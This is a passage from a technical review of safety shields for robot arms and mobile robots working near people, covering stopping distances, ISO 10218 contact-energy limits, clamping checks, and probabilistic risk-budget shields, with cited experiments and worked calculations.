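Much of the 0.85 metres is due to the 100-millisecond step between checks. With a 4-millisecond step, the gap needed for one more step and a stop is only about 0.56 metres. Halving the arm's speed, with the same braking force, halves its stopping time and quarters its stopping distance, so the required gap falls further, to about 0.29 metres. An arm that has started to brake may therefore pass the check again before it stops, and carry on slowly. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation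 in Human Environments*, say that shields of this kind can keep a robot working with a person about 0.2 metres away, as long as the sensors follow the person continuously.

The assumed speed of the hand has a similar effect. Thumm and colleagues use a limit of 1.6 metres per second, while other work from the same group uses 2. Both figures come with a reference to ISO 13855, the standard on how fast people approach machines. In the example, the lower figure would reduce the gap needed for one more step from 0.85 to 0.73 metres. The proof works with either figure, so the choice between them has to be justified separately.

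Recomputing the safe distance in each cycle can let an arm move much farther than a fixed zone would. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people stacking blocks, building towers, solving a puzzle, driving in screws and assembling robot modules next to a stationary arm. They then simulated how far a moving arm would have got along its path amid those movements. An arm that stopped whenever any part of the body came within 1.17 metres of its base covered 6.8% of the path it would have covered without protection. An arm that recomputed the distance in each cycle and stopped at the last possible moment covered 59.2%. Because the real arm was stationary, the recordings could not capture how people would behave near a moving one.

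*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard speed and separation monitoring still causes unnecessary stops, in part because it assumes that the person's velocity stays constant. Their method uses data on the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot while the arm brakes. This could prevent some stops. But if the method relies on the acceleration at the moment of measurement, the prediction could be wrong when a person suddenly changes direction. A limit on all possible accelerations would cover that change.

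### The first test with a learning arm

Robots that learn by trial and error are hard to shield because they try almost anything early in training. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) applied the Munich shield to such a robot in simulation. A six-joint arm stood on a table where a person was working. The learning algorithm chose a new target position for the joints five times a second. The shield checked the movement towards that target 250 times a second, so it could react to the person between the algorithm's decisions. It could also brake the arm at up to 10 radians per second squared, compared with a limit of 2 in normal operation.

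The person's movements came from a single motion-capture recording of somebody walking up to a table and working with a wrench. Thumm and Althoff shifted the person by up to 0.2 metres in each direction and varied the starting time by up to a second so that the algorithm could not memorise the recording. They trained the same algorithm with and without the shield on two tasks.

In one task, the arm had to reach random positions. Without the shield, it hit the person in about 20% of episodes. With the shield, there were no safety-critical collisions, meaning those in which the arm was still moving. Both versions ended up reaching the target in about 65% of episodes, although the unshielded one learned slightly faster. The shielded arm ran out of time in about 25%, mostly because the person stood in the way of the target.

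The other task placed the person on the shortest route to the target, so the arm had to wait or go around. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode in the first half of training and in about 25% of episodes in the second half, and it never learned to get past the person. The shielded arm learned to do so, again without a safety-critical collision. The simulation ended an episode when the arm collided, so the unshielded arm probably had few chances to explore beyond the person. If so, that rule accounts for some of the shield's advantage in this task. Thumm and Althoff also tried more frequent decisions and a large penalty for collisions, but neither made the unshielded arm learn better.

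The absence of collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A training run had 6,000 episodes. If these had been independent encounters, the 3/n rule would put the collision rate below about one in 2,000, but they were variations on one recording of one person, who walked and used a wrench and never lunged. The simulation also assumed that the arm follows its planned path exactly, which no real arm does. If the assumptions hold, the proof already rules out such collisions. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the software does what the proof requires and that a robot can still learn with the shield in place, which seems enough for a first demonstration.

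### When the person walks into the arm

In about 10% of the episodes with random targets, the person touched the shielded arm after it had stopped. Thumm and Althoff call this a "safe collision" and do not count it as a failure of the shield. There are good reasons for this, though it may look like a convenient way to reach zero failures.

Speed and separation monitoring does not cover what the person does once the robot has stopped. A stationary arm adds no energy to a collision, so walking into it is much like walking into a shelf. The recorded person also could not see the arm, so a real person would presumably step around it more often.

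The proof also depends on this choice, because every failsafe trajectory has to end in a state that stays safe whatever the person does. If touching a stationary arm counted as a failure, no state would meet this condition with a person within walking distance, since the arm is bolted to the table and the person can always walk up to it. The induction would then have no base case, and no shield could guarantee safety. This is why the toy workbench only required the arm to avoid touching the person *while moving*.

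Stopping is not always enough to make a robot safe. An arm that stops with a knife in its gripper can still cut someone who stumbles into it, so its designers have to cover the blade or make the arm hold it in a harmless position. A two-legged robot is safe at a standstill only while its motors keep it upright.

### Tests on real arms

Schepp and colleagues tested the computation of reachable sets on a real arm that moved along a fixed path. A person wearing motion-capture markers walked slowly towards it, threw punches at its gripper, tried to headbutt it and put down a box beside it. The arm stopped in time in every case, and all the markers stayed inside the computed sets. The punches and the headbutt make this a tougher test than the recording with the wrench, but it was a staged demonstration in a laboratory with an excellent tracking system. *Effortless creation of safe robots from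 modules through self-programming and self-verification*, by Althoff, Giusti and colleagues, is the source of SaRA's formulas and body limits. It also reports a user study, which mainly measured how long the robot stood idle.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to robots that learn from human demonstrations. It shields *diffusion policies*, neural networks that turn random noise into a short sequence of movements like those in the demonstrations. Such a network plans several movements at once, and it can fail badly in situations that the demonstrations did not include. Römer and colleagues therefore fit a smooth path through the whole sequence, and their shield only slows the arm along that path. They also withhold the arm's speed from the network, so that slowing or stopping the arm does not give it unfamiliar input.

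In one test, a real robot arm put red blocks into a box while a person took green blocks from the same table. The arm had to stop before any contact. Over 30 runs, the shielded arm completed the task in 80% and never violated this rule. Without the shield, it completed the task in 77%, one run fewer, and violated the rule in 67% of the time steps.

Römer and colleagues count a violation whenever the arm is moving and the regions that it and the person could reach overlap. The two-thirds figure therefore measures how often the unshielded arm's safety depended on the person not making a bad move, not how often the arm hit the person. The shield checks the same condition before it lets the arm move, so its absence of violations shows that the checks ran fast enough on real hardware but does not independently confirm the speed limit.

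Thumm and colleagues measured how much work an arm gets done under the same rule while a person is using the workspace. A real arm, with a user doing the kinds of tasks the researchers had recorded earlier, covered 55.9% of the path that a simulated arm without a shield would have covered. This is close to the 59.2% from the simulation, which suggests that the moving arm did not change the user's behaviour much. The arm often stopped or slowed down considerably between pick-up locations. Where it might have trapped part of the user's body, it had to stop completely until the user had cleared the area.

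## Allowing contact that cannot injure

An arm that stops before anyone can reach it can still hand over a part by holding it still for the person to take. But it can't pick a screw off somebody's palm, and it spends much of its time waiting when a person works close beside it. Thumm and colleagues therefore want shields to prevent injury rather than all contact. A slow nudge against the forearm harms nobody, and an arm that is allowed to risk such contact can keep moving. ISO 10218 permits this in its power and force limiting mode, within limits for each part of the body.

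Someone then has to decide how hard a robot may hit a person. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask whether safety should mean avoiding only injury or also pain and discomfort. The standard bases its limits on the onset of pain. Pressure normally causes pain before it does damage, so these limits should leave some margin against injury.

### How much contact a body can take

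The limits draw on a study at the University of Mainz and on earlier recommendations from German accident insurers. The Mainz researchers tested 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which slow, sustained contact became painful. Tissue tolerates a brief bump better than a sustained press, so the standard permits at least twice the force when contact lasts less than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face.

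To turn a force limit into a limit on movement, engineers treat the tissue as a spring with stiffness k. A spring compressed until it pushes back with force F stores the energy

E = F²/(2k),

so a maximum force implies a maximum energy. For blunt contact, Thumm and colleagues take the limits from a 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2: 0.49 joules for the hand, 1.3 for the lower arm, 1.6 for the chest and 0.11 for the face. An object of 100 grams has about 0.49 joules after falling half a metre.

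The evidence behind these figures is uneven. Thumm and colleagues report that several later studies of blunt contact seem to confirm them, although the results vary widely. For edges and points, they cite tests in which the standard's limits were too high to prevent skin damage. Zanella and colleagues add that the standard describes its data as restricted and open to revision. Direct evidence on minor injuries is scarce because most injury research used post-mortem specimens, crash-test dummies and reconstructions of accidents.

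How much a contact hurts depends on its area as well as its energy, because the area determines the pressure. A needle and a foam ball can deliver the same energy with very different results. In the model that Zanella and colleagues analyse, doubling the area doubles the permitted speed, and a narrow tool lowers it.

### When the person cannot move away

If an arm bumps into a hand in mid-air, the hand gives way. If the hand is resting on the table, the arm can crush it. The standard's collision model shows how much this matters. It represents the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. When the spring is fully compressed, it has absorbed the energy

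E = ½ · (m_R·m_H)/(m_R + m_H) · v²,

where v is the speed of the impact. The robot's effective mass m_R describes how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact, and m_H does the same for the body part.

In one test by Thumm and colleagues, the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms. The standard gives a hand 0.6 kilograms. If the tissue may absorb 0.49 joules, the formula permits an impact at 1.4 metres per second. A clamped hand can't recoil, which amounts to making m_H infinite. The formula then reduces to half the effective mass times the speed squared:

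½ · 4.26 · v² = 0.49, so v = √(0.98/4.26) ≈ 0.48 metres per second.

Clamping therefore cuts the permitted speed by about two thirds, even with the same energy limit.

Zanella and colleagues conclude that the standard may underestimate the risk of clamping, especially for the neck, hands and arms. It lowers the force limit for sustained contact but still calculates the speed as if the trapped body part could recoil. The standard also estimates the robot arm's effective mass as half of its moving mass, plus the load. This estimate is often too cautious, but it can be too low in some positions of the robot arm.

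A robot can safely move much faster if its controller can identify what it might hit. For a Franka Panda arm without a tool, Zanella and colleagues calculated average permitted speeds of 2.2 metres per second towards a hand, 1.5 towards the chest and 0.22 towards the face, provided that clamping is impossible. A controller that cannot identify which body part is near, or whether it could be clamped, has to assume that the arm could clamp the face. The permitted speed is then 0.10 metres per second, using the standard's estimate of the arm's mass.

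### How SARA shield checks a contact

SARA shield, the power and force limiting system by Thumm and colleagues, supplies this knowledge while the robot is running. Like the stopping shield it builds on, it plans one more step followed by a full stop, and computes where the robot and the person could be in the meantime. It then goes through every combination of robot link and body part:

1. If the link and the body part cannot meet, there is nothing to limit.
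2. If they can meet, check whether the link could clamp the body part.
3. Compute the kinetic energy of the arm's motion up to and including that link. Joints further out do not count.
4. Compare this energy with the limit for the body part, the shape of the link or tool, and the type of contact.
5. If every combination passes, take the step. Otherwise slow down along the planned path, using the last stop that passed the check, until a check succeeds again.

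For the second step, SARA shield initially treats clamping as possible whenever a body part could touch both a link and a fixed surface, or two links at once. This would happen constantly during close work, so the shield uses further tests to rule out clamping. One rules it out if the gap is wider than the body part, using a thickness that 95% of people do not exceed. Another rules it out if the whole link is moving away from the surface. This test must cover more than the nearest point, because the near end of a rotating link can move away from a table while the far end swings towards it. The shield also ignores pairs of links that cannot trap anyone because of how the robot is built.

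A gap too wide to trap one hand may still trap two hands on top of each other. SARA shield therefore treats body parts that could be touching as a single part, adds up their thicknesses and applies the lowest of their limits.

The table shows some of the energy limits that Thumm and colleagues use, and the maximum speeds that the simple formula above gives for an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms. SARA shield may require lower speeds because it counts the energy of all the joints involved.

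| Contact | Limit if clamped | Speed | Limit if free | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Blunt, hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Blunt, chest | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Edge, hand | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Wedge, hand | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |

The limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times the energy allowed for a blunt object, probably because they are based on different kinds of harm. The limits for blunt objects come from the standard and reflect pain, while those for sharp shapes come from tests of skin damage on substitutes for human tissue. Thumm and colleagues assume that human skin behaves like that of animal dew claws. The limits for sharp tools are therefore meant to prevent wounds, but the contact may still hurt.

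### What is proved and what is measured

The proof establishes that the robot never brings more than the permitted energy into a contact, provided its assumptions hold. These include a top speed of 1.6 metres per second for every human body part and a known bound on sensor error. The clamping check also needs a map of every surface that could trap someone, including a trolley that a colleague has just parked beside the bench. The separate claim that the permitted energy does not injure anyone rests on the experiments behind the limits.

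Thumm and colleagues also assume that people do not actively move into a painful contact, so the impact speed never exceeds the robot's own speed. This assumption makes their guarantee narrower than that of a stopping shield. They criticise an earlier method for assuming that the person stands still, but their own shield accounts for the person's movement only when it predicts where contact could happen, not when it calculates how hard the contact would be.

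Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. By the collision formula, a hand that swings into a stationary arm at 1.6 metres per second absorbs about 0.7 joules, which is above the limit of 0.49, and no shield can prevent that. But if the arm is also approaching at 0.48 metres per second, the energy rises to 1.1 joules, and the arm's motion contributes part of it. If someone reaches past the arm without noticing it, the guarantee covers them only if they move slowly enough.

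### Speed gains and contact tests

To measure the gain in speed, Thumm and colleagues ran SARA shield and several other methods on their recordings of six people at work. The table shows how much of its unprotected path the simulated arm covered under each:

| Method | Blunt tool | Sharp tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% |
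| Stop at the last possible moment | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Earlier energy-based method, person assumed to stand still | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| SARA shield, every contact treated as clamping | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% |

Most of the improvement over a stopping shield comes from permitting contact at all, and the clamping check adds about ten percentage points. This added gain makes sense for sharp tools, whose limits differ greatly between free and clamped contact. It is puzzling for blunt tools, because their published limits are the same in both cases and the check should make almost no difference. On a real arm with a person working beside it, SARA shield covered 93.7% of the path, compared with 55.9% for the stopping shield. Thumm and colleagues set the tool to a sharp edge for this test, so the improvement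 does not depend on the puzzling result for blunt tools.

The researchers also tested how hard the arm hits in clamped contact by having it strike a certified measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They made five measurements for each of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none exceeded the force limit. They told the shield where the body part was, so the test covers the energy control but not the tracking of a person.

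To test free contact, Thumm and colleagues had the arm strike a pendulum and used its swing to measure how much energy it had received. The energy stayed below the chosen limit for every mass they tried. They treat this as evidence about the robot's kinetic energy, but a pendulum registers only the energy that reaches it, and the arm could have had more. The test is still reassuring because a person could be injured only by the energy that reaches them.

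### Predicting force, capping energy

A shield can also predict the contact force directly. In *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), Liu and Althoff modelled a hand as a mass with a spring and a damper, and controlled the robot's arm so that its gripper behaved similarly. They then had the robot collide with a free hand and with one resting on a table, and fitted a model to each case so that every recorded force lay within the predicted range. Before each movement, their shield calculates the highest force either model allows and compares it with the standard's limits.

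For free contact, the calculation includes hand speeds of up to 2 metres per second, so it covers the careless reach that SARA shield leaves out, but it assumes that the person does not push against the robot. The model also needs a wide margin of roughly 80 newtons in either direction to cover all the forces recorded with a free hand. Liu and Althoff prove a bound on the force in the fitted model. More collision tests are needed to establish whether that bound holds for other people's hands, and Thumm and colleagues object that the method would need such tests for each new robot and body part, with a wide range of people. The method has so far covered only blunt contact between a hand and the end of the robot arm.

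A simpler approach caps the energy of the whole arm and ignores where the person is. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, use the barrier function h = K_max − K, where K is the arm's kinetic energy and K_max is the cap. The barrier condition then becomes

dK/dt ≤ γ·(K_max − K),

so the arm may gain energy only slowly as it approaches the cap. Califano and colleagues prove that the filter's correction never adds energy to the arm overall, so it acts purely as a brake.

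In tests on a Franka Panda arm, the filter kept the arm's energy below the cap of 1 joule when the target position jumped by 40 centimetres. Without the filter, the energy reached 2.3 joules. When a taut string holding the arm back was released, the filter absorbed most of the sudden motion, but at the highest setting of γ the arm briefly exceeded the cap, probably because its motors could not follow the commands quickly enough.

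A person who pushes the arm can also raise its energy above the cap, because the filter's model does not include the push. Califano and colleagues show that under a steady push with power P, the energy can settle at P/γ above the cap. With γ at 50 per second, a push of 10 watts would add 0.2 joules. When they pushed the arm by hand, its energy exceeded a cap of 0.3 joules. Giving the filter an estimate of the push reduced the excess to nearly zero. The excess matters most if the arm could swing into a second person. *Safe, Passive Control for Mechanical Systems with Application to Physical Human-Robot Interactions* (2020) warned that an earlier energy-based barrier could become dangerous after such a push, because its control law was not well defined outside the safe set.

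### Taking objects from a person's hand

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) capped the energy of a robot that has to touch people to do its job. They trained a controller in simulation to pick small objects off an open palm, using a reward that favoured gentle contact and penalised forces above 50 newtons, which they treat as the threshold of discomfort. A version rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of simulated episodes. The final version did so in 0.2% and succeeded in 87% of attempts, compared with 33% and 56% for two standard methods for learning under constraints.

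On the real arm, Mulkana and colleagues added a shield that caps the kinetic energy of the gripper at 0.30 joules. They assume a moving mass of 0.93 kilograms, which gives a top speed of 0.80 metres per second. If the controller commands a higher speed, the shield scales it down without changing the direction.

Twelve healthy participants each held out five objects in two positions, three times, for 360 handovers in total. The force on the palm stayed below 7 newtons in 95% of the trials and below 10 in all of them. These gentle contacts show that a learning robot can take objects from people's hands. But Mulkana and colleagues did not run the real robot without the shield, so the gentleness may be mostly due to the learned controller rather than the shield. They had also asked the participants to be cautious, and some participants moved their hands to help the robot. In a separate set of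 reaches, the robot missed its target by more than a centimetre half the time. The published statistical analysis is more consistent with eight participants than with twelve, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Mulkana and colleagues say that the energy cap guarantees a force below 50 newtons, but they do not derive this. A rough check suggests that it doesn't hold in general. With the stiffness that Liu and Althoff measured for a hand resting on a table, 29,900 newtons per metre, the spring formula gives

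F = √(2 · 29,900 · 0.30) ≈ 134 newtons.

A palm held out in the air gives way, so the force on it would be lower. The assumed effective mass looks low for an arm and a gripper. If the true value is higher, the arm carries more than 0.30 joules at the permitted speed. The proof shows that the arm stays within the speed limit, but the evidence that forces are low comes from the 360 handovers.

### Sharp tools, carried objects and vulnerable people

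Most of the evidence so far concerns blunt contact with healthy adults, but robots also carry screwdrivers and sheet metal. Thumm and colleagues therefore set separate limits for sharp shapes. These limits seem to slow the robot only slightly, since SARA shield was almost as fast with a sharp tool as with a blunt one. Designers who don't know what the arm will pick up could always treat its gripper as a sharp edge.

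This is a good reply for hands and arms, but not for the face. For free contact between a sharp tool and the head, Thumm and colleagues reuse the standard's limit of 0.11 joules for blunt contact. Under that limit, an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms could bring a blade towards someone's face at 0.23 metres per second. Their limits also have no separate entry for the eyes. It would be safer to forbid this kind of contact and stop the arm early, as the stricter shields do.

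A carried object also adds to the kinetic energy. If the arm picks up 2 kilograms that the shield's calculation does not include, the arm and load together have about 0.72 joules at the speed that should have given 0.49. The shield can correct for this if someone enters the object's weight or the arm measures it. An energy limit does not prevent burns if the arm spills hot coffee on someone.

The Mainz study tested healthy adults, and its figures may be too high for children or for people with fragile skin or brittle bones. A shield like SARA can work with any set of limits, and lower ones would still be practical, because a quarter of the energy permits half the speed, but someone has to establish the lower limits. A factory can control who works beside the robot, which is much harder in a home or hospital. Robots there may have to guide or support people for minutes at a time, and Zanella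 and colleagues note that current standards do little to address the strain that prolonged contact can put on muscles and joints.

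## Limiting risk with a probability model of the person

A stopping shield guards against the worst movement a person could make. That suits an arm that can stop within a fraction of a second, but it can leave a robot that has to travel among people barely able to move. For example, a delivery robot driving along a hospital corridor at 1 metre per second might need half a second and 0.25 metres to stop. If people may walk towards it at 1.6 metres per second, it has to stay at least 1.05 metres away from everyone. In a corridor two metres wide, it would have to drive very slowly whenever it met somebody, although nearly everyone would have walked past it.

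Sometimes every action a robot can take carries some risk. When someone steps out of a doorway in front of a loaded cart, braking and swerving may both leave some chance of a collision, so a shield that allows only riskless actions would block every option. Designers can instead accept some probability of harm and build a shield that keeps it small. Such a shield needs a model of how likely each of the person's possible movements is.

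### Turning a person into transition probabilities

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP) whose state contains the positions of the robot and the person. The robot chooses its action, and then the person moves at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The person's behaviour is therefore part of the transition function.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues estimate such probabilities by counting how often another agent takes each path from where it stands. They group the recordings into rough zones according to where the robot is relative to that agent, such as near or far and north or south. If a person at a junction turned left in 30 of the 200 recordings in which the robot was near and to the north, the model gives a left turn in that situation a probability of 15%. Using rough zones reduces the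 number of recordings needed, but it assumes that the agent reacts the same way wherever the robot is within a zone.

Estimating probabilities by counting can miss rare behaviour, which matters more for people than for most other things a robot might meet. If nobody lunged in 10,000 recordings, the model gives lunging a probability of zero, and the shield treats it as impossible. But by the 3/n rule, the recordings show only that the rate is below 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

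Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, modelled people more directly. They started from an existing model of how people walk along a pavement while collecting litter and avoiding obstacles, of a kind that researchers derive from experiments in a virtual environment. In each situation, the model gives a score q to turning left, going straight on and turning right. The probability of a movement m is then

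p(m) = e^(q(m)/τ) / Σ e^(q(k)/τ),

where the sum runs over all possible movements k, and the *temperature* τ controls how erratic the person is. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, the favourite rises to 87%. No possible movement gets a probability of exactly zero, which avoids the drawback of counting, but somebody has to choose the temperature, and the probability of rare movements depends heavily on it.

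The model also has gaps, because it considers only the nearest obstacle and so does not define what a person does when two are equally near. In these cases, Junges and colleagues let an imaginary opponent choose between the candidate probabilities, which turns the MDP into a *stochastic game*, a model that combines chance with worst-case choices. This seems a sensible compromise because it still uses the data wherever the model is defined and limits worst-case assumptions to the gaps.

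They then used a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability that a model meets a stated requirement, to find the best strategies for a robot crossing the same area. On an 8-by-8 grid, in a version without gaps, one strategy had a 92% chance of crossing within 10 steps without a collision and a 93% chance of doing so within 30. A more patient strategy had chances of 90% and 99%, which reduced the chance of failing the 30-step limit, through a collision or a late arrival, from 7% to 1%. The games were much harder to solve, and finding a good strategy for one on an 11-by-11 grid took about 70 hours.

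Model checking also revealed flaws in the model of the person. On a larger grid, most of the simulated walkers followed wavy paths, taking more than 30 steps to cover about 20 cells, and in many cases they had a substantial chance of leaving the grid. The strategies are optimal only for people who walk like this and who either ignore the robot or treat it as a stationary obstacle. Junges and colleagues computed complete strategies rather than a shield, but a shield can use the same probabilities to check a strategy from another source.

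### The delta-shield

The delta-shield of Jansen and colleagues does this by comparing each action with the safest one available. For an action a, let val(a) be the lowest probability of reaching the unsafe set that the robot can still achieve after taking a, assuming it makes the safest choices from then on. Let optval be the smallest of these values among all actions available in the current state. For a chosen number δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows a if

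δ · val(a) ≤ optval,

and otherwise blocks it. An allowed action is therefore at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one. A higher δ makes the shield stricter. At δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it allows everything.

Suppose a robot near a person can stop, slow down or continue, and the risk of a collision in the next step is 1%, 2% and 10% respectively. If the shield looks only one step ahead, these figures are the values of the three actions. With δ at 0.5, the shield allows the robot to slow down, because half of 2% is no more than the 1% risk of stopping, but blocks it from continuing, because half of 10% is 5%.

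A relative limit always allows at least one action, since the safest action passes by definition, whereas a fixed limit could block every action in a dangerous situation. But a relative limit has odd effects when the lowest available risk is high or zero. If the safest action has a risk of 50%, a shield with δ at 0.5 also allows one with a risk of 90%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any. Designers can soften these effects by changing δ from state to state, which Jansen and colleagues permit even while the robot is running.

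They tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man and on a simulated warehouse, with ghosts and forklift trucks in place of people. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, partly because a learned model's errors build up as it predicts further ahead. The table shows how many of 300 training games a learning algorithm won.

| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
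| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. In the warehouse, the forklift that the algorithm controlled completed 16% of its training runs when it had no shield and 71% when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit. The shield greatly improved learning, but it did not come close to preventing all collisions.

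Two of the shortcuts that made the computation feasible would be questionable around people. Jansen and colleagues treat the risks from different agents as independent, which is reasonable for forklifts but less so for a family walking together. They also lower δ whenever the robot stops making progress and restore it afterwards. A robot surrounded by people and unable to move would therefore start to accept more risk just when it is closest to them.

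### How allowed risks add up

The definition assumes that the robot makes the safest choices after the action in question, but nothing forces it to. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability. In the example, the shield allows the robot to slow down instead of stopping at every step. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one collision in fifty steps is

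1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%,

compared with 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, for a robot that always stops. With smaller risks, the total over fifty steps would be about twice as high as for always stopping. So in this simple case the shield does limit the total relative to the safest behaviour, but it does not keep the total below any figure that the designers might have chosen.

Looking further ahead can make the shield more lenient. Over ten steps, a robot that always stops has a collision risk of 9.6%. If it continues for one step and then stops for the other nine, the risk is 17.8%. Half of 17.8% is 8.9%, which is less than 9.6%, so with δ at 0.5 the shield now allows the robot to continue. Both figures include nine steps of unavoidable risk, which makes the difference between the first steps look smaller. The shield repeats the same comparison at each step, so it never intervenes when a controller continues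 all ten times, even though the collision risk is then 65%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that the problem is a lack of memory. In one example, an agent makes three moves, the last with an unavoidable 10% risk. At each of the first two, it can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% risk. Its total risk is 10% if it takes neither optional risk, 19% if it takes one, and 27% if it takes both. With a limit of 20%, the second risk is acceptable only if the agent declined the first. A delta-shield with δ at 0.5 allows both, because its decisions depend only on the current state.

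### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

One remedy is a shield that keeps track of the risks already taken. Ideally, it would keep every controller's total risk below the limit and never interfere with a controller that would stay below it unaided. An ordinary shield does both when the limit is zero, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can do both in general when the limit is strictly between zero and one. The proof is short and can be explained with a robot in a corridor.

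At a junction, the robot meets a person coming from the left or from the right, with equal probability. In either case it can wait, which is harmless, or drive on, which always causes a collision. The limit on the total risk is 50%. A controller that drives on in only one of the two cases, whichever it is, has a total risk of exactly 50%, so the shield should not intervene. A controller that drives on in both cases has a total risk of 100%, so the shield has to stop it in at least one of them.

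Suppose the person comes from the left and the controller proposes to drive on. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with the first controller, which was within the limit. If the shield allows it, it has to block driving on when the person comes from the right, or the third controller would exceed the limit. But then it interferes with the second controller. Whether the proposal is acceptable depends on what the controller would have done if the person had come from the right, and the shield observes only this trip.

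A shield could avoid the dilemma if it knew the controller's whole strategy in advance, but much of the appeal of shields is that they work with controllers nobody can interpret. The theorem seems less troubling than it sounds for robots that work near people, because designers can keep the limit on risk and accept that the shield will sometimes block a controller that was safe enough.

Because the requirement limits only total risk, it can allow a controller to collide every time a particular situation arises. In the example, a controller that always hits people coming from the left counts as safe, because they appear on only half of all trips. Even with a limit of 1%, a controller could be certain to collide in a situation that arises on 1% of trips. Designers could combine the limit on total risk with a delta-shield, which would block such a collision wherever a much safer action is available.

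### Shields with a risk budget

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that fall short of the ideal, each based on different assumptions about the situations that did not arise.

The *optimistic shield* assumes that the controller would have taken the safest action in all of them. It adds up the extra risk the controller has taken on the current trip, weighting the risk in each situation by how likely that situation was. Once the sum would exceed the limit, the shield allows only the safest actions. It never interferes with a controller that is within the limit, but it can let other controllers exceed the limit. At the junction, it allows the robot to drive on in both cases.

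The *pessimistic shield* assumes that the controller takes the most dangerous action everywhere else, and allows a risky action only once the controller has been careful enough to offset the risk. This guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but the robot always has to wait at the junction. In the paper's experiments, the pessimistic shield was no more permissive than a shield that tolerates no risk.

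A *saturated shield* implements one of the acceptable compromises. For example, it might let the robot drive on when the person comes from the left but never when they come from the right. The total risk stays within the limit, and the shield cannot allow any further controller without exceeding it. Heck and colleagues prove that such a shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of the controller's past proposals. For each proposal, they calculate the highest total risk that any controller could reach if the shield also allowed it. If that risk is within the limit, they add the proposal to the shield. The result depends on the order of the log, because useless risks accepted early can leave too little of the allowed risk for useful ones.

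The shield can also expand the set of actions it allows while the robot is in use, but only between trips. It blocks a new risky proposal the first time and may allow it from the next trip on. If it updated immediately, it would approve driving on at the junction no matter which person came, and the total risk would again be 100%.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on a slippery corridor, two drone deliveries and the power management of a battery-powered device. The table shows results from the smaller drone delivery for a controller that ignores safety and has a 24% risk without a shield. Each cell gives the remaining risk, followed by the share of the controller's choices that the shield allowed. This variant of the delta-shield limits the difference between risks rather than their ratio.

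| Risk limit | No risk tolerated | Delta-shield | Built between trips | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 0.9%, 21% | 1.0%, 22% |
| 5% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 4.9%, 25% | 5.0%, 26% |
| 20% | 0%, 21% | 24%, 100% | 16%, 54% | 20%, 66% |

At a limit of 20%, the delta-shield allowed every choice and exceeded the limit, while the new shields stayed within it and allowed more than half of the choices. At 1%, the new shields allowed hardly more than a shield that tolerates no risk. Even a 1% chance of hitting someone on each trip would be far too high for a robot near people. The results were better with a careful controller, which had a risk of only 1.4% without a shield. At the 1% limit, the shield built from a log allowed 83% of its choices, compared with 55% when no risk was tolerated.

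The experiments also weaken Könighofer and colleagues' objection that tracking past risks is hard to compute. Even the slowest of the new shields checked about 700 choices per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. But the largest model had only about 87,000 states, none of the tasks involved a person, and the guarantee requires complete knowledge of the MDP.

### When the person's intention is hidden

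All these shields assume that the robot knows the current state. If the state includes what the person intends to do, the robot has only a belief about it, and the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

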